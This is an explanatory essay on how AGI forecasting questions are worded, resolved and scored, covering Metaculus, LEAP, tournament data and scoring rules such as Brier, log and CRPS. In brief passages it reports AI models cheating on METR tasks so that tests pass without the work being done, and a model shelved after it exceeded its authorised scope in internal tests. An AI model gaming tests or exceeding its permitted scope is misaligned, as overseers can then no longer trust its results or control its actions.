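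The answer may well depend on the fallback rule, which applies when no test result is reported. A test like this would be expensive and nobody is obliged to run it, so a capable system could exist without any report to prove it. If the question then resolved "no", forecasters would partly be predicting whether someone would pay for the test.

The source that a question relies on can also disappear. The Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that imitate a person in conversation, last took place in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) drew five forecasters, whose median answer was July 2031. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous" in March 2025, so none of the five received a score.

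Some events leave no public evidence. Benaich also predicts that an AI-led attack will steal the complete weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of a closed frontier model. Lee points out that people outside the company may never hear of such a theft. Milestones inside AI companies, such as the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher, are hard to judge for the same reason.

### Metaculus's questions about general AI

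People often quote two long-running Metaculus questions as forecasts of AGI. One is about "weakly general AI", and its criteria appear in an early version of the question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The other is about the "first general AI system", and the prediction market Manifold has a copy of its criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

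The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, combined the same kinds of criteria in its question about "advanced AI". Its 169 participants were experts and superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the criteria for the "advanced AI" question and the forecasters' dates for all three questions.

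| | Weakly general AI (early wording) | Advanced AI (2022 tournament) | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on Winograd schemas, which test what an ambiguous word refers to | High competency on questions from many fields | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a large question set |
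| Maths or programming | 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college admissions test | High competency on interview-level programming problems | 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Games or robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Learn the same game in 100 hours or less | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |
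| Median date, 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2060 (superforecasters), 2046 (experts) | 2040 |

All three questions require one unified system to do everything on the list. For example, Metaculus says the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem. But the lists test a few narrow abilities, and readers have to infer that a system with all of them is general.

The Metaculus questions on weakly general AI and the first general AI system can both resolve on a demonstration or on a confident and credible statement by the developers. Relying on developers' statements is risky because developers may want to impress investors. If people disagree about whether weakly general AI has been reached, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. For the first general AI system, a similar committee can declare the milestone reached even if nobody has demonstrated it.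 The official date for both questions is the day someone first publicly described the system, regardless of how long the judges take to decide.

Some clauses are outdated and could delay the official date for reasons unrelated to ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* records that AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the maths on the SAT is far easier. But the early wording allowed a qualifying system fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, presumably to exclude memorised answers. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, and outsiders cannot check what the training data included. Someone must also train the same system to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, which would earn a company very little.

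The resolution criteria for the first general AI system require it to assemble a model Ferrari. An AI that could do all office work but could not assemble the model would not meet the criteria, although it might already be transforming the economy.

At the end of October 2025, Metaculus had two "AGI dates" more than five and a half years apart. The median was 17 October 2027 for the easier question, Anthony's (2020), later titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and June 2033 for the first general AI system. By July 2026 the gap on Metaculus's own list had shrunk to about four years, but a journalist could still report very different dates depending on which question they cited.

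Wording does not explain every difference between forecasts, though. Hadshar considers the tournament's criteria weaker than Metaculus's criteria for the first general AI system, yet the superforecasters gave a date twenty years later than Metaculus forecasters did. The two groups must have disagreed about AI itself. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

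### Questions that a panel or a person decides

A question can also leave the verdict to people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. In spring 2026 it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

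- It can outperform the "90th percentile professional human employee" in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, in all sectors, by the standard of how people performed in 2025. It has to do so on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks" in the job.
- Its "inference cost", the cost of running it, is "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor".

This definition is demanding, and shorter versions leave out parts of it. A footnote on the institute's page refers to "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks but omits the cost. Lee keeps the cost but drops the requirement to succeed in every occupation. A system could beat nine lawyers in ten without beating the best one, and it could do 90 per cent of all office tasks while being useless in a few professions. Anyone comparing forecasts should therefore check the original definition.

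The reference to 2025 is useful because it fixes the standard. Professionals who work with AI will get more done each year, so without a fixed standard the system would have to outdo people already using it.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that the panel will agree before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. The summary "Experts expect AGI by 2050" omits that condition. The overall chance by 2050 is closer to 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). An overall chance of 50 per cent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 per cent. The conditional figures were 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so a straight line between them puts the unconditional median at about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from two separate answers.

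Panel votes are easy to misreport. Another LEAP question asked what percentage of panellists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objects that a share of panellists is not a probability. One forecaster might be certain that progress will be slow but expect 30 per cent of the panel to disagree. Another might expect a unanimous panel, with a 70 per cent chance that it chooses "slow". Both could answer 70 per cent despite holding different beliefs. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute agreed to correct a related mistake, which was to report the chance of each scenario without explaining that the question was which one would match reality best. The AGI question is sounder on this point because it asks directly for the probability of a majority.

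Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists, so the resolution depended on one person's judgment. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance by 2030, 20.5 per cent by 2050 and 74.8 per cent by 2100, while the tournament's AI experts gave 9, 46 and 87 per cent for the same years.

Appointing one well-informed judge, such as Bostrom, takes little effort, and he can recognise a kind of AGI that no list of tests covered. But forecasters then have to predict how strict he will be and whether he will say anything publicly, as well as how AI will develop. He was born in 1973, so any question that relies on his opinion in 2100 needs someone to succeed him as judge. A large panel depends less on any one member, although LEAP will also have to replace most of its members to vote in the 2060s.

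### Measuring transformation by economic growth

It is hard to judge whether AI has become transformative because the definition compares it with the Industrial Revolution, which took generations and which historians still argue about. Statisticians can instead check whether economic growth has passed a set threshold. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers surveyed participants using a definition under which AI would count as transformative if inflation-adjusted world output in any year exceeded 115 per cent of the highest output in any full earlier year.

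Comparing output with that of the highest earlier year excludes recoveries. Suppose world output falls from 100 to 80 in a war and then recovers to 95 in a single year. The economy has grown by 19 per cent that year, but output is still below its old peak, so the growth isn't transformative.

The choice of threshold makes a big difference. An economy growing at 15 per cent a year doubles in about five years, while one growing at 30 per cent, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, doubles in a little over two and a half.

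A growth criterion needs only a named data series and a rule about which revision to use, since statistical agencies often correct their figures years later. But it can produce both false positives and false negatives. The tournament's definition does not require AI to be the cause, so a boom driven by cheap fusion power would count. The definition excludes growth of 14 per cent a year for a decade, which would multiply world output by 3.7, and it could miss AI that transforms warfare or government without adding much to GDP.

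### How much wording moves the dates

The tournament's participants gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the AGI question. Among the superforecasters who also took the later survey, the median chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 was 21 per cent. The survey question was directly about AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or a comparably profound transformation. The superforecasters' median for that question was 13 per cent, even though the deadline was twenty years later. The experts' median fell from 45.5 to 25 per cent.

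Participants may have expected Bostrom to accept a lesser system, but that would not explain their answers about growth. Superforecasters gave a 3.8 per cent chance that output would pass the 115 per cent mark by 2070 when the question used the label "transformative AI", and a 3 per cent chance that it would do so by 2100 when the question described the growth without the label. Any growth that passes the mark by 2070 also passes it by 2100, so the second probability cannot be lower than the first. Hadshar notes that the survey offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion between forecasters. The Bostrom question also had only about 30 superforecasters, compared with 78 in the survey. Even so, the answers suggest that people were reacting to the wording more than relying on a settled view of the future.

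AI Impacts found a much larger effect in its 2023 survey of AI researchers, which produced the medians of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to economic deployment, but AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions. One question was about tasks and the other about occupations, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people ought to be able to do every job. So most of the 69-year gap looks like an effect of wording and is poor evidence of how long firms would take to adopt AI.

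Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI performing every task moved 13 years earlier, while the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that even when the definition stays the same, framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, for example when respondents give a probability for a set year rather than a year for a set probability.

The next survey in the series took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem. The 2023 survey gave an earlier date, 2047, for machines beating people at every task, which would include mathematics. The surveys had different respondents and were a year apart, but the passing of a year is unlikely to explain the later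 date, because forecasts were generally moving earlier. Respondents probably pictured a great mathematician when they read the mathematics question and an ordinary worker when they read the question about every task.

### What counted in 2026

Several AI results from 2026 would have left a loosely worded question without an answer.

In June, METR reported a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, of 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. The figure is higher when those attempts count as successes rather than failures. A question about whether any model would reach 40 hours by the end of the year could therefore resolve either way. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

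Cheating should count as failure if the forecast is about useful work, because an employer who asks for a working program has no use for one that passes the tests without working. But this rule has to be written into the question beforehand. METR had also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its results could not settle a question with a 40-hour threshold.

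ARC-AGI-3 raised a similar problem, because GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent depending on the software. Both scores are genuine, but the ARC Prize Foundation treats the lower one as the fair comparison between models, because each model then gets the same help. Someone who wants to know what a customer could achieve with the best available setup might prefer the higher one. The judge can't tell which score to use if the question specifies only "90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3".

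FrontierMath changed while forecasts about it were still open. Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 per cent of its problems, and Tier 4, the hardest part, went from 50 problems to 43. Judging forecasts on the original set keeps the exact question that forecasters answered, but its faulty answer keys can mark correct solutions wrong. The corrected set measures ability better, but using it changes the test after people have made their forecasts. Using the corrected set is usually better, provided the question's terms name the benchmark's maintainer and include official corrections. If a correction makes the test substantially easier or harder, the judge should be able to void the question.

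Resolution criteria should separate the date of an event from the date of the ruling, because the ruling may come years later. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations for fluid flow. On 24 October, Todd wrote that the proof had not yet received formal validation, which could take several years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, waits at least two years after publication before awarding it.

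Suppose a question asks whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. If an announced proof is enough, the question has already resolved "yes", perhaps wrongly. If the prize must be awarded by then, the question will resolve "no" even if the proof is correct. Metaculus's rule for dating AGI would work better. Judges would wait until mathematicians accept or reject the proof and, if they accept it, date the solution to September 2026. Forecasters would have to wait years for their scores, but the scores would be accurate.

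A forecasting question about AI solving a mathematical problem has to say how much of the work the AI must do. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asks whether AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. This wording avoids an argument over whether a person or the machine had the decisive idea, but someone still has to decide what counts as substantial assistance.

The last case is a model that exists but is not available to the public. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If a shelved model met the other criteria for AGI, Metaculus could count it from the day someone publicly described its abilities, but LEAP could not, because its definition requires a commercially available system. Release dates are easier for outsiders to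 check, but the development date is the relevant one if a forecast is meant to warn of what a model could do, including inside the company that built it.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Decisions to hold back a model also affect conditional forecasts. The AI Futures Project forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Such a forecast is useful to someone deciding whether to slow down. Sarma and colleagues recommend more conditional forecasts, because a government can learn little from an unconditional probability about whether its own actions would change the outcome.

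To turn a forecast that assumes no slowdown into an overall forecast, the forecaster also needs the probability of a slowdown and the chance of the milestone if one occurs. Suppose a slowdown has a 30 per cent chance, and the milestone has a 60 per cent chance without a slowdown and a 10 per cent chance with one. The overall forecast is then 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10, or 45 per cent, so the milestone is less likely than not even though it would be more likely than not without a slowdown.

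A forecast that assumes "no slowdown" also needs criteria for judging that condition. "No slowdown" could mean that no company holds back a release, that no company pauses training, or that governments do not intervene. OpenAI deliberately delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, but holding back a release need not slow the development of the next model. A judge could use a criterion such as "no halt of three months or more in the training of new frontier models at any of the three largest developers". Without one, a forecaster whose predicted date passes without the milestone can nearly always blame a delay.

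Voiding forecasts when the condition fails can also bias the record. Companies and governments are more likely to intervene, and so void a forecast, when AI is advancing quickly or behaving alarmingly. Many cases in which the milestone was close would then go unscored, and the scored cases would mostly be ones in which progress was slow. This would make conditional forecasts of early dates look worse than they should. Publishing an unconditional forecast alongside the conditional one avoids the problem, because the unconditional forecast is scored whether or not anyone intervenes.

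### Precise criteria or a trusted judge

A system can meet precise criteria without being what the question's writer had in mind. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It* points out that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but lacked the general intelligence even to play draughts. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* reports that programs in the Loebner contest did better with the judges if they imitated human typing errors, and it proposes testing whether AI can do useful work instead. People had taken success on both of these clear tests as a sign of intelligence, until someone found a way to pass them without much intelligence.

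The same could happen with Metaculus's question about the first general AI system. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* gave a 76 per cent chance that whatever resolves the question will not deserve to be called AGI. That figure is weak evidence, because only seven people had traded and the market's creator decides the answer by whether he feels comfortable using the word. But it is reasonable to worry that a system could pass any list of four tests without deserving the name.

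Leaving the verdict to people avoids this, but forecasters must then also predict how those people will judge. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* was to resolve "yes" if "industry experts" agreed that the milestone had been reached. One trader wanted to bet but rejected these terms because he thought industry experts were biased. The terms didn't specify which experts or how many had to agree, so he had reason to object even if the experts are honest. Judges' standards can also rise as they get used to capable machines, and forecasters have no good way to predict by how much.

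If the definition of AGI largely determines the forecast date, readers need to know which definition the forecaster had in mind. Lee considers a defence of Benaich that starts from the same premise but concludes that leaving the definition out may be more honest, which is reasonable for a slogan but not for a forecast.

For most AI milestones, the best approach is to ask one question with precise criteria and another that a panel judges, then estimate how closely the answers will match. For example, a forecaster might give a 60 per cent chance that some system will meet a list of criteria by 2030. They think the chance that a sensible panel would recognise AGI is 70 per cent if a system meets the list and 5 per cent if none does. Their forecast for the panel's verdict should be 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 5, or 44 per cent. A critic can dispute the 60 per cent, which is about technology, separately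 from the 70 per cent, which is about how well the list defines AGI.

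## How are forecasts scored, and how is calibration tracked?

One outcome isn't enough to judge a forecast of 44 per cent, because the forecast is compatible with both a yes and a no. Judging a forecaster takes many questions and a way of scoring each answer. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 20 per cent happen about 20 per cent of the time. Discrimination is how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. If a fifth of the events in a reference class happen, someone who gives each event 20 per cent is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

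### Penalties for a single forecast

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The obvious rule, which gives forecasters the probability they assigned to whatever happened, encourages exaggeration. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster gives the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. The honest answer, 17 per cent, scores 0.72 on average, while an answer of 5 per cent scores 0.80.

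Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster's expected score is best when they report what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that counting the forecasts that fell on the wrong side of 50 per cent is proper but not strictly proper, because it treats all forecasts on the same side alike. A forecaster who believes an event is 60 per cent likely would therefore get the same score by reporting 99 per cent.

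The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes p and reports x expects a penalty of

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (x − p)² is smallest when x equals p, so honesty is the best policy.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. With the sign reversed, it is a penalty. A forecast of x gets a penalty of −ln(x) if the event happens and −ln(1 − x) if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the expected penalty is −p ln(x) − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), and its slope with respect to x is (x − p) / (x(1 − x)). The expected penalty therefore falls until x reaches p and rises after that.

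The two rules score surprises differently, as the gold-medal result for AI at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025 shows. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and domain experts had given it 8.6 per cent.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier score | 0.95 | 0.84 |
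| Log penalty | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Brier score if AI had missed gold | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Log penalty if AI had missed gold | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The log penalties differ by 1.32, the natural logarithm of 3.7, because the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The Brier gap of 0.12 can't be converted into a ratio in this way. Because the Brier score can't exceed 1, it hardly distinguishes between very small probabilities. A forecast of 0.1 per cent would have scored 0.998, not much worse than the superforecasters' 0.95, but its log penalty would have been 6.9. Metaculus prefers log scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences. It also limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, since a forecast of zero would receive an infinite penalty if the event happened.

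*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out that strictly proper scoring rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters in different orders. Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster gave them probabilities of 0.5 per cent and 90 per cent, and another gave them 10 per cent and 50 per cent. The first has the better total Brier score, 1.00 against 1.06, but the worse total log penalty, 5.4 against 3.0. A tournament should therefore announce its scoring rule before anyone forecasts.

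### Scoring a forecast of a date

Most forecasts of AI milestones spread probability over many possible dates. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) handles this by asking, for every date z, whether the milestone had arrived by then:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

F(z) is the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by date z, and y is the actual date. The term 1[y ≤ z] is 0 before the milestone arrives and 1 from then on. The CRPS is a Brier score for each date, added up over all dates. It is proper because forecasters get the best expected Brier score at each date by reporting the probability they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, list the CRPS, Brier and logarithmic scores as strictly proper.

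Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50 per cent by 2028, 80 per cent by 2029 and 100 per cent by 2030. If it arrives in 2028, the yearly penalties are 0.04, 0.25, 0.04 and 0, which add up to 0.33. If it arrives in 2030, they add up to 0.93. A forecaster who named a single year with certainty would receive a penalty equal to the number of years they missed by. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) describes how the yearly version of the score penalises probability more heavily the further it lies from the outcome.

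*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* criticises the CRPS for giving better scores to outcomes near the middle of a forecast, even when the forecaster thought them unlikely. For example, a forecaster might give 45 per cent to 2028, 10 per cent to 2034 and 45 per cent to 2040, perhaps because they expect either quick success or a long halt. Their CRPS penalty is 2.4 if the milestone arrives in 2034, but 3.0 if it arrives in 2028 or 2040. The log score would penalise them more for 2034 because it depends only on the probability they gave to the actual outcome.

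Metaculus scores date forecasts with a log score, the logarithm of the probability density at the actual date, after adding a small uniform amount everywhere to prevent extreme scores. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) still has an advantage for AI milestones because it penalizes near misses less heavily. A milestone's official date often depends on details of wording, and a forecaster who was confident of November shouldn't be penalized heavily because the qualifying announcement came in December.

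### What makes up a Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into calibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the questions. Put all forecasts with the same probability into one group. Group k has n_k forecasts of p_k, and a share o_k of its events happened. If N is the total number of forecasts and o is the share of all events that happened, then

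average Brier score = Σ n_k(p_k − o_k)² / N − Σ n_k(o_k − o)² / N + o(1 − o)

The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero if every group's frequency matches its stated probability. The sum subtracted from it measures discrimination and is large if events happened often in some groups and rarely in others. The final term, uncertainty, depends only on the questions.

For example, suppose three forecasters give probabilities for the same 100 events, 20 of which happen. The first knows only the base rate and says 20 per cent every time. The second says 10 per cent for 80 events, of which 8 happen, and 60 per cent for the other 20, of which 12 happen. The third sorts the events the same way but is overconfident, and says 2 per cent for the 80 and 90 per cent for the 20.

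| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.160 |
| Well-calibrated sorter | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.120 |
| Overconfident sorter | 0.023 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.143 |

The overconfident forecaster scores better than the base rate despite poor calibration, because knowing which events were likelier improved the score more than exaggerating the probabilities worsened it. Poor calibration is also easier to correct. Anyone with this record could replace the 2% forecasts with 10% and the 90% forecasts with 60%, but no such adjustment would help the first forecaster tell which events were likelier.

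The uncertainty term makes it misleading to compare Brier scores from different sets of questions. If only 2 per cent of events happen, someone who always forecasts 2 per cent scores about 0.02, which looks excellent but takes no skill. Metaculus avoids this problem with its Peer score, the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, so a question that everyone finds easy adds little to anyone's score.

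### Calibration curves and small samples

To draw a calibration curve, the scorer sorts forecasts into bands, such as 0 to 10 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent. Each band becomes a point, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means events in that band happened more often than the forecaster predicted.

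With few questions, points stray far from the diagonal by chance. A calibrated forecaster who gives 10 per cent to each of 20 independent questions expects two of the events to happen. There is about a 13 per cent chance that four or more happen, in which case the forecaster would appear to have given at most half the true probability, and about a 12 per cent chance that none happen. A test that flags four or more events would also miss real errors. If the true chance of each event is 20 per cent, twice the forecast, three or fewer happen 41 per cent of the time.

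Estimates of calibration improve slowly as the number of questions grows. For forecasts of 10 per cent, the standard error of the observed frequency is 6.7 percentage points with 20 questions, 3 points with 100 and 1.5 points with 400. In a calibration curve with ten bands, these counts apply to each band separately. The olympiad forecast is a single question, and a calibrated forecaster who says 2.3 per cent will see the event happen about once in 43 such forecasts. The result is some evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3.7, that the experts had the better view of AI, but it can't establish that either group was badly calibrated.

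These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI rarely are. One change in training methods can raise scores in mathematics, coding and reading at the same time. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI progress is fast, and that each of 20 milestones has a 40 per cent chance of arriving on time if it is and a 2.5 per cent chance if it isn't. A forecaster who doesn't know whether progress is fast should give every milestone 10 per cent. The chance that eight or more arrive on time is then about 12 per cent, compared with about 1 in 2,400 if the milestones were independent.

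A common approximation for the effective number of questions is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between outcomes. Twenty questions with an average correlation of 0.3 carry about as much information on average calibration as three independent ones. A run of surprises on AI benchmarks may therefore reflect a single mistake about the pace of progress, and a run of successes may reflect a single correct guess. Metaculus gives highly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments, which stops one lucky guess about the pace of AI from deciding the winner. This weighting doesn't add evidence about calibration, so forecasters still need questions from different periods.

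### Scoring before the milestone arrives

A forecast for AGI may stay open for decades, but parts of it can be scored sooner. Suppose someone said at the start of 2024 that a milestone had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2025, 30 per cent by the end of 2027 and 50 per cent by the end of 2032. The milestone had not arrived by the end of 2025, so the first probability has a Brier score of 0.01. If the milestone arrives during 2027, the second will have a score of 0.49. A milestone that hasn't arrived by the end of 2027 hadn't arrived by the end of 2025 either, so these scores overlap heavily and should not be counted as separate successes.

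The other approach treats the open question as censored, as AI Impacts did with unsolved conjectures. The scorer knows only that the milestone takes longer than the time elapsed so far, so the log penalty is −ln(1 − F), where F is the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by today. The penalty is 0.11 for a forecaster who gave 10 per cent and 0.92 for one who gave 60 per cent. When the milestone arrives, the scorer replaces this with the penalty for the actual date.

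Leaving out the open questions would make almost any forecaster's dates look too late. For example, a forecaster might give each of 40 milestones a median date of 2035 and a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Four arriving by then would match the forecast. But someone who ignores the 36 that are still open will find that each of the four came at least seven years before its median, and will wrongly conclude that AI is progressing faster than forecast.

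Early resolution can also give forecasters a reason to report probabilities they don't believe. Consider a two-year question where the event has a 30 per cent chance of happening at the end of the first year and no chance after that. If the platform averages scores over the time the question stays open, the first year's forecast makes up the whole score if the event happens but only half of it if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 30 per cent then gets the best expected score by answering 46 per cent in the first year. Metaculus removes this incentive by scoring the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as zero, so the first year has the same weight either way.

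This rule gives forecasters only a weak incentive on very long questions. Anthony's question on weakly general AI opened in January 2020 and is due to close in January 2200. If the milestone arrived in September 2027, forecasts would have counted for less than eight of those 180 years, and everyone's score would shrink to about 4 per cent of its full size.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the answer. Organisers recruit people with strong track records, divide them into separate groups and ask each person to predict the median forecast of another group. Closer predictions earn larger prizes.

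Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another could coordinate on a lazy answer. For example, if three forecasters win only when their forecasts match, they could all predict zero deaths from pandemics over the next century, and none would gain by changing. Karger and colleagues argue that this strategy stops working if everyone knows that at least one person will research the question properly, because the others then do best by finding out what careful research would show. The argument also assumes that careful researchers expect one another to reach the same answer.

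Someone with private information may still leave it out, because the other group doesn't have it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 per cent. Collusion is also a risk, but organisers can limit it by keeping team membership anonymous.

Reciprocal scoring did well in an experiment in June 2021. After exclusions, 1,284 people forecast quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices for the end of that month. Karger and colleagues promised $100 each to the five people in one group with the best Brier scores, and the same to the five in another group whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a random draw for the same prizes. The main measure was the squared error of each person's median forecast, standardised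 so that lower is better. The typical result was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. The difference between the two scoring methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.40).

Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03). That result needs caution because the measure, which added up the squared distances of five percentiles from the true value, isn't a proper score. A forecaster would do best on it by giving the same number for all five percentiles, even when uncertain.

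The experiment, reported in a preprint without peer review, supports reciprocal scoring for questions about the next few weeks but only weakly supports using it for AGI. The squared errors confirmed that the superforecasters who served as the target were good at short-term questions. Nobody knows whether any panel is accurate about 2050, and well-informed people who study AI don't converge on one answer. In 2022, someone who privately thought olympiad gold had a 20 per cent chance, but guessed that the superforecasters would say about 2 per cent, would have won more by saying 2. Reciprocal scoring can reward effort on a distant question, but it can't reveal an error that the whole panel shares.

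### What a good record contains

Every one of these scores depends on knowing what the forecaster said and when. A usable entry has a time stamp, a probability, the version of the resolution criteria and the reason for any revision. An invented log for "AGI by 2030" might look like this:

| Time | Probability | Criteria | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2027, 09:00 | 12% | Version 1 | Base rate, adjusted for trends in coding |
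| 20 June 2027, 14:30 | 15% | Version 1 | A new model did better than expected on office work |
| 4 September 2027, 11:15 | 22% | Version 2 | The test now covers 30 occupations, not 50; no change of view about AI |

Most of the rise came from an easier test, but without the last two columns, a reader would think the forecaster was steadily losing confidence that AGI is far off. The reasons also let others check later whether the forecaster counted the same evidence twice.

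Metaculus records exactly how long each forecast stands before its author changes it, and one that stood for an hour counts for a twenty-fourth as much as one that stood for a day. Its public record of forecasters' reasons is less systematic, consisting of comments and votes on "key factors". For example, in October 2025 the second most popular factor shown for Anthony's question was AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna.

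The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys forecasters in waves. One wave ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025 and collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, 2025). The panel released the results on 10 November. Comparisons of those forecasts with events should use the collection dates, since eight weeks is long enough for a new model to change people's minds. The panel's great strength is that it collects forecasters' reasons, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.7 million words of them. The paper also finds that disagreement between experts accounts for about half the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest, so a record that keeps only the median loses the disagreement.

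### Testing for predictable drift

A forecaster's revisions can reveal flaws in their forecasting before any question resolves. If they expect their probability next month to be 30 per cent on average, they already have reason to say 30 per cent today. A rational forecaster's probability for a fixed event should therefore not move in a predictable direction.

The probability can still change when nothing happens. In Davidson's model with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2 per cent in 2020 to 2.4 per cent at the start of 2027 if AGI hasn't arrived. But there was a 1.9 per cent chance that it would arrive in those seven years, which would have raised the probability to 100 per cent. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, equals the original 4.2 per cent.

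A median date is under no such constraint, so it can move in a predictable direction. In the same model, seven years without AGI move the median from 2383 to 2397, and a forecaster using the model could have predicted that delay with 98 per cent confidence. The predictable move can also be towards an earlier date. Suppose someone gives 45 per cent to 2030 and 55 per cent to 2050, and expects to learn next year which is right. Their median is now 2050, but its expected value next year is 2041.

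A sound test of a forecaster's revisions tracks, over many questions, the probability that a milestone will arrive by a fixed date. The revisions should average about zero, and earlier ones shouldn't help to predict later ones. By the time a question resolves, its squared revisions should add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. For a forecast that starts at 10 per cent, that is 0.09. A much larger average means that the forecaster overreacts to news.

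Metaculus's dates for AGI are worth analysing this way because they have shifted so much. Most of the early medians come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the October 2022 dates from Hadshar's report, and the later ones from Metaculus's own pages.

| When | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
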